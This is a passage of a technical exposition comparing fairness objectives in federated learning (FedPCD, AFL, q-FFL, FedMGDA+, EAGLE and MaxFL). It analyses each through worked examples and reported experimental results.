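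The convergence question is still open in general. *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (2026) lists average drift at optimum as one alternative to the older measure, which most analyses still use. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) describes the effect of heterogeneous data on federated averaging as "not fully settled".

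### When clients disagree about the answer

The argument from rich models depends on clients agreeing on the right answer to the same input. Some papers, including *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026), call disagreement about that answer concept drift, which is unrelated to client drift.

Suppose two clients see the same inputs but disagree on the correct answer for a fraction d of them. On each disputed input, a single model can be right for at most one client, so the two clients' accuracies add up to at most 2 − d. If they disagree on 20 per cent of inputs, their average accuracy can't exceed 90 per cent. Two clients that each reach 92 per cent alone therefore can't both gain from any shared model. A bigger network or more data doesn't change this limit.

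The digit experiment described earlier is an extreme case. If its two groups label images 0 or 1, with 1 meaning odd in one group and five or more in the other, they disagree on the digits 1, 3, 6 and 8. If the digits are equally common, a shared model that isn't told which group an image comes from can average at most 80 per cent accuracy across the two groups, while a good local model gets nearly everything right.

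Different label mixes can also create disagreement, even among clients that label every image by the same rule. For example, a 3 and an 8 might be equally likely to produce a certain smudge. At a client where 90 per cent of the 3s and 8s are 3s, the best guess is 3, which is right 90 per cent of the time. At a client with the opposite mix, the best guess is 8. A shared model has to give both clients the same answer, so its accuracy on those smudges averages 50 per cent across the two. A rich model can therefore serve clients with different label mixes as long as the inputs leave little doubt about the answer.

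### Wider networks and pretrained starts

Even when one model could serve everyone, federated averaging still has to find it. Jian and Liu (2025) prove in *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg* that the distance between the clients' models after local training shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the network's width. In the limit of infinite width and with small enough steps, federated averaging produces the same model as ordinary training on the pooled data.

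They tested this on ten clients with very different label mixes. They drew each client's label shares from a Dirichlet distribution, the usual method, with its parameter α set to 0.1. Smaller values of α make the clients less alike. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 44.9 percentage points lower than with an even split of the same data. Making the network 32 times wider reduced the gap to 2.4 points. For residual networks, a deeper design, a 16-fold increase in width reduced it from 44.6 to 14.8 points.

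Starting from a pretrained model has a similar effect. *Where to Begin?* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 federated methods on four image and text data sets, starting either from random weights or from a model trained on public data. The pretrained start raised accuracy by up to 40 per cent and greatly narrowed the gap between training on similar clients and training on dissimilar ones. It also reduced the differences between training methods, and the choice of server optimiser mattered more than any correction for heterogeneity. Clients' updates pointed in almost unrelated directions from random weights but were better aligned from pretrained weights. The paper notes that public data may not exist, or may represent some users better than others.

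Later results mostly agree. In *Federated Learning with Workload Reduction through Partial Training of Client Models* (2025), pretraining helped most when the clients' data differed strongly. *FedLWS* (2025) reports that a pretrained network under plain federated averaging reached 86.74 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 and 91.30 per cent at α = 1, and that the paper's correction added less than 0.3 points to either. For large pretrained models, *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning* (2024) finds that a single round of averaging performs about as well as many, which leaves little room for drift correction to improve the result.

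But pretraining doesn't always rescue the average. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) gives accuracies for plain federated averaging on CIFAR-10 when each client holds only some of the ten classes:

| Classes per client | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.50% | 37.87% |
| 3 | 55.31% | 58.31% |
| 5 | 67.64% | 71.75% |
| 10 | 73.39% | 84.50% |

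With two classes per client, the pretrained start made things worse. A client guessing at random between its own two classes would be right half the time. If the clients cover the ten classes evenly, the global model's average accuracy on their images is below 50%, even though the clients agree on how images should be labeled.

These experiments mostly compare the global model with one trained on evenly split or pooled data. They don't compare it with each client's local model, so they can't show how many clients are satisfied.

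### Keeping the average and adding constraints

As a compromise, *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) keeps the average update but adjusts it whenever it would hurt a client.

1. The server averages the sampled clients' updates as usual.
2. It scales the average and every client's update to length 1. Call the results g₀ and gₖ.
3. It finds the direction d closest to g₀ that satisfies gₖ · d ≥ τ for every client k. To a first approximation, a small step along d lowers client k's loss if this product is positive, and τ sets the minimum progress.
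4. It scales d to the length of the original average and moves the global model by that amount, times a server step size.

If the average already satisfies every constraint, the server leaves the average's direction unchanged. Each round includes only a few clients, so the server also stores the latest update from every client that took part in the previous ten rounds and applies the same constraint to it.

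Suppose clients 1 and 2 both send the update (1, 0) and client 3 sends (−0.6, 0.8). The average is (0.47, 0.27). Its dot product with client 3's update is −0.07, so that step would slightly raise client 3's loss. With τ = 0.1, FedPCD takes the step (0.40, 0.36) instead. Client 3's dot product rises to 0.05, and the dot product for clients 1 and 2 falls from 0.47 to 0.40.

Irshaid and colleagues tested FedPCD with 100 clients on three image data sets, at three levels of heterogeneity and with 5 or 10 per cent of clients in each round. It had the highest mean accuracy in all 18 combinations and the highest accuracy among the worst-off tenth of clients in 17. Its gain over federated averaging was largest on the most heterogeneous version of CIFAR-10 (α = 0.01) with 5 per cent of clients per round, where the worst tenth averaged 18.74 per cent under federated averaging and 52.88 per cent under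 FedPCD. FedLF, the next best method in that setting, reached 38.58 per cent. FedPCD matched federated averaging's final accuracy in 10 to 44 per cent of the rounds. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the worst tenth stayed below 8 per cent under every method at α = 0.01.

Most of the improvement comes from the server's memory. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at α = 0.01, with 10 per cent of clients participating in each round.

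| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst tenth of clients |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 57.47% | 29.93% |
| FedPCD without memory | 59.26% | 29.65% |
| FedPCD with memory, τ = 0 | 74.31% | 57.55% |
| FedPCD with memory, τ = 0.01 | 74.84% | 58.03% |

Without the memory, the constraints do not help the worst-off clients. At α = 0.01 most clients hold little more than one class, so a round of ten clients can easily miss several classes, which the remembered updates restore. FedPCD's gain therefore seems to come mainly from reducing noise in the average, which is a training problem, and much less from resolving conflicts between clients.

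These accuracies also don't show whether the clients would want the model. When α is 0.01 and there are ten classes, a client's most common class should make up, on average, about 92 per cent or more of its images. If its test images follow the same mix, always guessing that class will usually be more accurate than a global model with a mean accuracy of 75 per cent.

FedPCD protects clients by constraining the direction of each step. Irshaid and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee that any client's loss falls in every round, or that a client reaches a given accuracy. They prove that every client's gradient shrinks to zero, assuming the constraints can always be satisfied with some margin. For bowl-shaped losses, the model then approaches every client's optimum at once, which is possible only if the clients have the same optimum and so there is no mismatch. In the two-hospital problem, once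 the model lies between the two local estimates, one hospital's update points up and the other's points down. No direction gives both of them progress, so FedPCD's constraints have no solution. The server also has to see each client's update separately, so FedPCD, unlike plain averaging, isn't compatible with secure aggregation.

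## The case for protecting the worst-off client or equalising gains

The average loss can fall even if one client does much worse, as long as many others each improve a little. Several alternatives rule out or discourage such trades. Some minimise the largest loss or give more weight to clients with large losses. Others allow only steps that help every client, or are designed to give all clients the same gain over their local models.

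### The worst-case objective

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, ask what data the finished model will face. The average objective assumes that it will face the clients' data in the proportions in which they supplied it, and this can be wrong. In their example, a federation trains mostly on expensive phones, and 70 per cent of their owners are technical users. Among the owners of most other phones, only 5 per cent are. Their method, AFL, therefore minimises the loss on the least favourable mixture of the clients' data:

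min over w of max over p of Σₖ pₖ · Lₖ(w)

Lₖ(w) is client k's loss, and the weights pₖ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The maximum over p puts all the weight on the client with the largest loss, so AFL minimises the largest client loss. If the plausible mixtures are known, the server can restrict p to them, but this gives the clients less protection.

AFL updates the model and the client weights p together. At each step, the model moves down the gradient of the weighted loss, and each pₖ rises in proportion to client k's current loss. The server then replaces p with the nearest set of valid weights. Clients with high losses therefore gain influence. For convex losses, Mohri and colleagues prove that the average of the models from all steps approaches the worst-case optimum, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of steps.

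They also prove that the average objective can leave the worst-off client with a needlessly high loss even with unlimited data. The proof uses two clients that always see the same input. Client 1's label is always 1, and client 2's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model assigns each label a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability.

| Objective | Probability of label 1 | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss |
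|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Worst-case | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Each client alone | 1 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |

The worst-case objective lowers the largest loss by 0.14. But client 2 ends up with exactly the model it would have trained alone, and client 1, whose label never changes, gets a model that assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two labels, which raises its loss by 0.41.

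The same trade-off appears in the experiments, but it is milder. Mohri and colleagues divided the Adult data set, which is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, into 413 people with doctorates and 32,148 without. They also trained a language model on documents and film dialogue, and measured its performance by perplexity, which is lower for better predictions.

| Group | Average objective | AFL | Group's own model |
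|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate (accuracy) | 69.6% | 71.5% | 73.6% |
| No doctorate (accuracy) | 82.2% | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| Documents (perplexity) | 97.0 | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| Dialogue (perplexity) | 62.5 | 78.5 | 61.0 |

AFL helped the worse-off group in both experiments. But all four groups did better with their own models than with either shared model, so the number of satisfied groups would be zero under both objectives. The dialogue group lost very little by joining under the other objective, but a lot under AFL. In a third experiment, on three kinds of clothing, AFL raised accuracy on the hardest class, shirts, from 71.2 to 74.5 per cent and slightly raised overall accuracy. Each group there held only one class, so comparing the shared models with the groups' own models would have been meaningless.

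AFL works best with a few large clients. If any client might receive all the weight, the model's error on new data depends on how much data the smallest client has. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that this makes the guarantee loose for phones, which typically have only a few hundred examples each. Mohri and colleagues recommend grouping clients, for instance by native language or by the app they type in. AFL then protects the groups, so a client unlike the rest of its group can still do badly.

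### Giving high losses more weight

The worst-case objective ignores every client except the worst-off. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, propose a compromise called q-FFL, which raises each loss to a power before averaging:

minimise Σₖ pₖ · Fₖ(w)^(q+1) / (q+1)

Here the pₖ are fixed and usually proportional to the amount of data each client has. The gradient of client k's term is pₖ · Fₖ(w)^q · ∇Fₖ(w), so the client's usual gradient is multiplied by its loss to the power q. At q = 0 this is the average objective. At q = 1, a client with a loss of 2 has twice the weight of a client with a loss of 1 and the same pₖ, and at q = 5 it has 32 times the weight. As q grows, the solution approaches AFL's.

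The idea comes from α-fairness, a family of rules for dividing a communication network's capacity among its users. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) notes that q-FFL replaces users' utilities with clients' losses and sets α to −q, which leaves out proportional fairness, the well-known case where α = 1.

Changing q also changes how steep the objective is, so each value of q would normally need its own step size. Li and colleagues avoid this by tuning the step size once, at q = 0, and calculating the others from it. Each client trains as usual, multiplies its update by its loss to the power q, and sends the result with a bound on the steepness of its term in the objective. The server divides the sum of the updates by the sum of the bounds. The server needs only these two sums, so the method is compatible with secure aggregation.

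The results below compare q-FFL with the average objective on four data sets.

| Data set | q | Mean accuracy, average objective | Mean accuracy, q-FFL | Worst tenth, average objective | Worst tenth, q-FFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8% | 79.0% | 18.8% | 31.1% |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3% | 87.7% | 43.0% | 69.9% |
| Tweets | 1 | 65.1% | 66.5% | 15.9% | 23.0% |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1% | 52.1% | 39.7% | 42.1% |

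The worst-off tenth gained on all four tasks, with little loss in the mean. The vehicle task has two classes, and under the average objective the worst tenth of the sensors did worse than random guessing. The best value of q ranged from 0.001 to 5, and Li and colleagues suggest training with several values and choosing among the resulting models on validation data.

Li and colleagues also tested AFL on the two small data sets from the AFL paper. On Adult, accuracy for people with doctorates was 69.9 per cent under the average objective, 73.0 under AFL and 74.4 under q-FFL. Mohri and colleagues report 73.6 per cent for the group's own model, but the two papers' baselines differ by about a point for the other group, so q-FFL's lead is too small to show which is better. Li and colleagues don't train local models for comparison, because their aim is uniform accuracy. The MaxFL experiments, covered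 in the next section, include a count of the clients that q-FFL satisfies.

### Noisy data and levelling down

Both objectives treat a high loss as a sign that the model serves a client badly, but a client's loss may be high because its data are hard to predict. Suppose client A's loss is w² and client B's is (w − 1)² + 2. These losses arise, for example, when each client estimates the mean of its records and measures loss by mean squared error, which is the squared distance of w from that mean plus the variance of the records. A's records are all 0, while B's have mean 1 and variance 2, and no choice of w can reduce that variance.

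| Objective | w | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 2.05 |
| q-FFL, q = 5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Worst-case | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal losses | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Equal loss gaps | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Each client alone | 0 and 1 | 0 | 2 |

B has the larger loss for every w between 0 and 1, so the worst-case objective is minimised at B's best model. Compared with the average objective, this lowers B's loss by 0.25 but quadruples A's. Equalising the losses requires moving w past B's best point, which returns B's loss to the 2.25 it had under the average objective and raises A's to nine times its value under that objective.

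Levelling down means reducing a difference by harming the better-off without helping the worse-off. Erraji and colleagues point out that requiring exactly equal losses forces levelling down whenever clients' data differ in difficulty. No client's loss can fall below its own lowest achievable loss, so a loss common to all clients must be at least the lowest achievable loss of the client with the hardest data, which is 2 in the example.

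Penalising the variance of clients' losses has the same weakness. q-FFL with q = 1 and equal weights already includes a variance penalty, because the mean of the squared losses equals the square of the mean loss plus the variance. *FAIRVAR* (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025) limits the problem by defining the fairest model as the one with the lowest variance among those whose average loss is within a tolerance of the best possible. This excludes models that are equal only because they are bad for everyone. But in the example, a tolerance of 0.25 is enough to move w from 0.5 to 1, the worst-case answer.

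Kharaghani and colleagues also propose penalising the variance of clients' gradients. In the example, the two gradients differ by 2 at every w, so this penalty is constant and w stays at 0.5. On standard data sets, they report that the penalty reduces differences in accuracy between clients while keeping mean accuracy roughly the same.

The server can't tell whether B's extra 2 is noise or a lie. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of such a lie in *FedMGDA+* by having the doctorate group in the Adult dataset add a constant to its reported loss. AFL and q-FFL did slightly better than FedMGDA+ before the attack, but under attack their accuracy fell almost to that of a model trained on the doctorate group alone.

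### Steps that harm no participant

Hu and colleagues apply the worst-case objective to changes in the clients' losses rather than the losses themselves. In each round, their method looks for the step that minimises the largest change, maxₖ (fₖ(w) − fₖ(w_t)), where w_t is the current global model. Any constant in a client's loss cancels out.

1. It collects the sampled clients' updates and scales each to length 1, so that a client can't gain influence by multiplying its loss.
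2. It finds non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the updates as short as possible.
3. It moves the model in the direction of that shortest sum.

*AdaFed* (2024), a later method of the same kind, explains that the shortest sum is either zero or a direction in which a small step lowers every participant's loss. In the earlier example with updates (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), the shortest sum is (0.2, 0.4). Scaled to the length of the average update, it gives all three clients progress of 0.24, whereas the average gave the first two 0.47 and the third −0.07. The number of clients sending each update does not affect the shortest sum, which would be the same if 99 clients sent (1, 0).

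If the shortest sum is zero, the model is Pareto-stationary. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) defines this as a point where no single direction decreases all the objectives. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model is better for some client without being worse for another, and every Pareto-optimal model is also Pareto-stationary.

Pareto stationarity is a weak condition. In the example with clients A and B, the gradients are 2w and 2(w − 1), which have opposite signs whenever w is between 0 and 1, so every such w is Pareto-stationary. So are the endpoints, where one client has its ideal model. Training that starts at w = −1 stops at 0, with a loss of 0 for A and 3 for B. Training that starts at w = 2 stops at 1, with losses of 1 and 2. *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, makes the general point that such methods converge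 fairly quickly but don't let users control which solution they get. The condition does exclude w = 1.5, the equal-loss model, since a slightly smaller w would be better for both clients.

Rao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Multi-Objective Learning with Controlled Pareto Frontiers*, try to restore control by treating the clients' losses as the coordinates of a point and constraining this point to a cone around the line on which all losses are equal. A narrower cone requires more equal losses, but it can be too narrow to contain any Pareto-optimal model. In the example, this happens when the cone extends less than about 18 degrees from the line, because the losses of w = 1, the Pareto-optimal model with the most equal losses (1 and 2), lie at that angle.

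Hu and colleagues' full method, FedMGDA+, also limits how far the weights can move from preset values. A limit of 0 gives ordinary averaging with scaled updates, and a limit of 1 gives the unrestricted shortest sum. With a limit in between, a step may raise some participant's loss. On CIFAR-10, FedMGDA+ had a larger share of participants whose training loss did not rise in a round than the methods Hu and colleagues compared it with. The share approached 100 per cent when clients used all their data for each step and the step size shrank over time. It stayed lower with batches of 10 images, because the updates were only noisy estimates of the gradients.

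The guarantee covers only the clients in the current round, and it compares the new global model only with the previous one. A hospital's loss may fall in every round and still end up higher than its local model's loss would have been. Irshaid and colleagues also object that these methods replace the average direction even when that direction would have helped every client.

### Equalising loss gaps

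Subtracting each client's best local loss from its loss removes the noise from the comparison. In the example, the loss gaps are w² for A and (w − 1)² for B, which are equal at w = 0.5. The average objective gives the same answer here because the two loss curves have the same shape, but the two objectives usually give different answers.

Erraji and colleagues' method, EAGLE, adds a penalty for unequal gaps to the average objective. With K clients counted equally, it minimises

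F(w) = (1/K) · Σₖ Lₖ(w) + 2λ · Var(r₁, …, r_K)

where rₖ is client k's loss gap, Var is the sample variance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of F is an average of the clients' gradients with these weights:

vₖ = 1 + 4λ · K/(K − 1) · (rₖ − r̄)

r̄ is the average gap. A client whose gap is larger than average has a weight above 1, and a client that gains more than average from joining has a weight below 1.

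A client's weight turns negative if its gap is more than (K − 1)/(4λK) below the average, and the client then trains to increase its own loss. In the example, at w = 0.8 with λ = 1, A's gap is 0.64 and B's is 0.04, so A's weight is 3.4 and B's is −1.4. Both clients push w down towards 0.5, although B's loss is lowest at w = 1.

In practice, a client doesn't know its best possible loss, so Erraji and colleagues have each client estimate it by training the best local model it can on part of its data and measuring that model's loss on the rest. In each round, a client measures its gap under the global model, trains with its current weight, and returns the model and the gap. The server averages the models and calculates the weights for the next round, so they are always slightly out of date. The server also rescales the weights to a fixed overall size, which keeps training stable and preserves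 their signs.

This procedure suits hospitals better than phones, because every client has to train a good local model and take part in every round. It also relies on clients to report their losses honestly. Adding a constant to both losses doesn't help a client, but understating its best local loss makes its gap look larger and raises its weight. A hospital with few records could understate that loss by accident, because it estimates the loss from the few records it sets aside.

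Erraji and colleagues prove that EAGLE approaches a stationary point of F at the usual rate, with an error proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Because F contains differences between losses, it may have several local minima even if each client's loss is bowl-shaped, and training may not find the lowest. They also bound how much EAGLE can worsen the average objective, but part of that bound, of order λ²Γ², remains however long training lasts. Γ is the largest difference between two clients' gaps under any model, so the potential harm to the average is greatest when the clients are most unlike each other. Neither result guarantees that any client's gap will be negative.

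### What EAGLE achieved

In their first image experiment, Erraji and colleagues trained a linear model on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, which they divided very unevenly among ten clients (α = 0.1).

| Method | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Accuracy | Variance of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.106 | −0.459 | 69.2% | 0.033 |
| AFL | 0.152 | −0.477 | 68.7% | 0.037 |
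| q-FFL, q = 1 | 0.104 | −0.464 | 69.2% | 0.032 |
| EAGLE, λ = 1 | 0.073 | −0.381 | 68.7% | 0.020 |
| EAGLE, λ = 5 | 0.203 | −0.245 | 65.0% | 0.020 |

Under every method, the average largest gap is positive, so typically at least one client loses by joining. AFL's largest gap is higher than that of federated averaging or q-FFL, although AFL is meant to protect the worst-off client. EAGLE with λ = 1 has the lowest, but the evidence for an improvement is weak, because its average is only 0.033 below that of federated averaging, while the standard deviation across runs is 0.123 for EAGLE and 0.170 for federated averaging. EAGLE's reduction in variance across clients is larger relative to the noise. It comes partly from the client that gained most, whose advantage over its local model shrank from 0.459 to 0.381. Raising λ to 5 didn't reduce the variance further and nearly tripled the largest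 gap.

In another experiment, Erraji and colleagues trained a convolutional network on DirtyMNIST, which contains both digits that people find easy to read and ambiguous ones. They gave each of five clients a different proportion of ambiguous digits, from none to all.

| Method | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Accuracy | Variance of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | −0.083 | −0.877 | 88.9% | 0.081 |
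| AFL | −0.016 | −0.822 | 88.2% | 0.083 |
| EAGLE, λ = 0.3 | −0.099 | −0.896 | 89.7% | 0.086 |
| EAGLE, λ = 1 | −0.002 | −0.506 | 84.3% | 0.034 |
| EAGLE, λ = 3 | 0.322 | 0.140 | 81.8% | 0.005 |

Here every client gains from plain federated averaging. With λ = 3, EAGLE almost equalises the gaps, but on average even the client that fares best is worse off than it would be alone. The satisfied share falls from five out of five to none. This happens because, with five clients and λ = 3, a client's weight turns negative once its gap is 0.067 below the average. Under federated averaging the smallest gap is 0.79 below the largest, so it must be at least 0.16 below the average, and EAGLE would therefore train that client to do worse.

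At λ = 0.3, both the largest and the smallest gap are slightly better than under federated averaging, but the variance is slightly higher. Choosing by variance alone would therefore favour federated averaging, which is worse for the clients at both ends. Erraji and colleagues discuss levelling down and say that the method depends on careful tuning of λ.

### What equal gaps guarantee

If all clients have exactly the same gap, they all gain or they all lose, so none benefits at another's expense. Because equal gaps can mean that everyone loses, a server should check the largest gap, which shows whether any client would be better off alone, before it looks at the variance of the gaps.

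Equalising gains can also be a poor choice when every client gains. In the earlier example with two hospitals of 5 records and one of 25, the global model lowers each small hospital's expected error by 0.45. The large hospital has much less to gain, since even the weighted average of the three estimates that suits it best would lower its error only from 0.40 to about 0.34. Equal gains would therefore limit the small hospitals to about 0.06 each, although they could gain more without leaving the large hospital worse off than it would be alone. A unit of loss may also matter more to one client than to another. Erraji and colleagues mention a parallel proposal, desert fairness, that aims for performance in proportion to each client's best local loss.

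Minimising the largest gap avoids some of these problems. If any model gives every client a negative gap, then so does the model that minimises the largest gap, because its largest gap is at least as low. A variance penalty does not guarantee this. Minimising the largest gap also gives no reason to make a client worse off unless doing so helps the client with the largest gap.

But this protection can leave every client worse off than training alone if no model suits them all. Suppose 99 hospitals have a true mean of 0 and one has a true mean of 0.5. Each has 100 records with variance 1, so its expected error alone is 0.010. The average objective puts the model close to 0, which gives the 99 similar hospitals an expected error of about 0.0001 and the unusual one 0.245. Minimising the largest expected loss, minimising the largest gap and equalising the gaps all put the model halfway, at 0.25.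 Every hospital would then have an error of 0.0625, even if the server knew the true means. That is much lower than before for the unusual hospital, but it is about six times what any hospital would have alone, so the 99 that gained under the average objective now lose too.

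## The case for maximising the number of satisfied clients

Protecting the one unusual hospital made the other 99 worse off than they would be alone. A server could instead accept that some clients will be worse off and try to keep their number small. With 99 similar hospitals and one unusual one, the plain average already does this. Plain averaging and this objective give different results when outliers are numerous or distant enough to pull the average away from everyone, as in the federation of two similar hospitals and one outlier.

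MaxFL, a method by Cho and colleagues, trains a single global model to satisfy as many clients as possible. Their 2022 paper *To Federate or Not To Federate* presented an earlier version called IncFL. They argue that if dissatisfied clients leave, the server has less data to train on, and the next model may satisfy even fewer. A high satisfied share also suggests that many newcomers could use the model without training it further.

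### From a count to a trainable objective

Maximising the satisfied share means minimising the number of clients whose loss fₖ(w) is at or above their threshold ρₖ. Gradient descent can't do this directly, because a small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Clients also don't know fₖ, their expected loss on fresh data. MaxFL therefore replaces fₖ with the training loss Fₖ, and the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve:

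minimise (1/K) · Σₖ σ(Fₖ(w) − ρₖ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. A client far below its threshold adds almost 0 to the sum and one far above it adds almost 1, so the objective approximates the share of unsatisfied clients.

The sigmoid's slope at x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient of the objective is

(1/K) · Σₖ qₖ · ∇Fₖ(w), where qₖ = σ(Fₖ(w) − ρₖ) · (1 − σ(Fₖ(w) − ρₖ))

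This is the gradient of the average objective with each client's contribution multiplied by qₖ. Cho and colleagues' pseudocode for the method omits the factor 1 − σ, which greatly changes the weights for clients above their thresholds.

| Loss minus threshold | Weight from the gradient | Weight in the printed pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
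| 2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

The gradient gives the most weight to clients near their thresholds, where a small improvement is most likely to change the count. Clients that are already well satisfied or very badly served get little weight. If the weight were σ alone, the worst-served clients would have the most influence, much as they do in q-FFL. The gradient formula is correct and matches the rest of the paper, including a test in which clients gain no influence by exaggerating their losses.

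Because the sigmoid levels off, the objective limits how much harm to any one client can count. If a client's loss is already 3 above its threshold, any further increase adds at most 0.047 to its term. Lowering the loss of a client at its threshold by 0.2 reduces that client's term by 0.050. MaxFL would therefore accept an update that did both, however large the first client's loss became. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method may sacrifice a few clients, and suggest adjusting the thresholds, for example by setting them all to the same constant. But clients with noisy data would have the most difficulty meeting a common constant.

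Using the training loss is easier to justify for the global model than for the threshold. Cho and colleagues argue that a model trained on many clients' data is unlikely to overfit any one client's data, and they found that its average training and test losses were nearly identical. But in their experiments the threshold is the training loss of the client's local model, which can easily overfit a small data set. If it does, the threshold is lower than the local model's loss on new data, and the client can count as unsatisfied even though the global model would serve it better.

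### Training and the convergence guarantee

MaxFL changes little in the usual training round.

1. The server picks m clients at random and sends them the global model.
2. Each client measures the model's loss on its own training data, subtracts its threshold and calculates qₖ.
3. It trains for a fixed number of local steps, as in federated averaging, and returns qₖ with the change it made to the model.
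4. The server multiplies each change by the client's qₖ, adds up the results, and scales the total by η/(Σₖ qₖ + ε), where η is a step size and ε a small positive constant.

The scaling in step 4 compensates for the small weights, which never exceed 0.25 and may all be tiny early in training. Clients need to store only their thresholds between rounds, so the method suits phones as well as hospitals. If clients multiply their changes by qₖ before sending them, the server needs only two sums and can use secure aggregation. To let clients leave, the server makes participation compulsory for a few rounds, then picks only from clients that the current model satisfies. A client that has left can return if a later model satisfies it.

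Cho and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches a stationary point of the MaxFL objective, where its gradient is zero. They assume that the clients' losses are smooth, that their gradients are bounded and that the clients aren't too different. Over T rounds, the smallest expected squared gradient then shrinks roughly like one over the square root of T. The proof uses the pseudocode's weights to bound the objective's curvature, but the correct weights give a smaller curvature, so the conclusion still holds. The proof also sets ε equal to m. The weights add up to at most m/4, so in the case the theorem covers, the scaling in step 4 varies by no more than a quarter and can't do much to make up for tiny weights.

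A stationary point of this objective may satisfy few clients or none. If every client's loss is 10 above its threshold, every weight is about 0.00005, so the gradient is close to zero even though the model satisfies no client. The objective can also have several minima. Suppose two clients estimate their means as 0 and a third estimates its mean as 3. One minimum is very close to 0 and suits the first two clients, and the other is very close to 3 and suits only the third. Training that starts above 3 will normally stop at the minimum near 3. A later comparison shows the same thing with five clients.

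### Why the curve must level off

Mean estimation shows why MaxFL needs a sigmoid. Cho and colleagues write client k's training loss as (w − θ̂k)² plus its threshold, (θ̂k − θk)². The loss minus the threshold is therefore (w − θ̂k)², which is never negative. On its training data, a client can at best match its threshold, and only when w equals its own estimate, θ̂k.

The usual smooth replacements for a count are convex, which means that their slope never falls as the loss rises. Any strictly increasing function h of this kind gives the two-client objective

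h((w − θ̂1)²) + h((w − θ̂2)²)

With two clients, each term is a convex function with its minimum at one client's estimate, and the sum is symmetric about the midpoint. Its only minimum is therefore the midpoint, which is also the answer federated averaging gives. If the function returns the gap unchanged, the objective is the one that federated averaging minimises. With three or more clients, a function that gets steeper gives distant clients more weight than plain averaging does, which moves the model towards the outlier.

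With the sigmoid, a client at distance x from the model pulls on it with a force proportional to x · σ(x²)(1 − σ(x²)). The force grows with distance at first, peaks at about 1.022, and then fades. At the midpoint the two clients pull equally hard in opposite directions. If both are closer than 1.022 and the model moves slightly towards client 1, client 2 now pulls harder and brings it back. If both are further away than that, client 1 pulls harder and the model keeps moving towards it. So if d is half the distance between the two estimates, the midpoint stops being a minimum when

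1 + 2d²(1 − 2σ(d²)) < 0

which happens once d exceeds about 1.022.

A tiny change in the data can abruptly turn a compromise into a model for a single client. At d = 1.022, each new minimum is about 0.32 from one estimate and 1.72 from the other, and at d = 1.5 each is within 0.002 of one estimate.

With three clients, MaxFL returns the plain average if their means are all similar, and roughly one client's local model if all three are very different. Counting satisfied clients has its clearest advantage when, as described earlier, MaxFL averages two similar clients and ignores an outlier. The same fixed distances determine how far away the outlier has to be for MaxFL to ignore it. The table gives the lowest point of the objective when two clients' estimates are 0.

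| Third client's estimate | Plain average | MaxFL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.322 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.390 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

In the earlier example with an outlier at 0.5 and 100 records per client, MaxFL would therefore give practically the same result as the plain average, which tripled the similar clients' expected error.

### What the lower bound promises

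The expected satisfied share under plain averaging falls exponentially as clients diverge. Cho and colleagues prove a contrasting result for two clients under MaxFL. At any local minimum of the objective, the expected satisfied share is at least

exp(−1/γ²)/16

where γ² is the variance of each client's own estimate. The bound doesn't depend on how far apart the true means are.

The proof shows that every local minimum lies between the two estimates and within 2 of one of them. Suppose the model is at a minimum within 2 of the lower estimate. The client with that estimate is satisfied if the estimate is too low by more than half its distance from the model. That distance is at most 2, so being too low by more than 1 is always enough. If the error is normal with variance γ², this happens with probability at least exp(−1/γ²)/4. The bound is then halved because the two estimates may come out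 in the wrong order, and halved again because the model may not satisfy the other client.

The guarantee approaches zero as clients collect more data, because the chance of missing by more than 1 does too. If the records have variance 1, the bound is 0.023 with one record per client, 0.001 with four and 0.000003 with ten. The lower bound for MaxFL exceeds the upper bound for plain averaging only if γ_G², the squared half-distance between the true means, is greater than 5 + 17.3γ². The two bounds therefore prove that MaxFL satisfies more clients only if the means are at least 4.5 apart, however much data the clients have.

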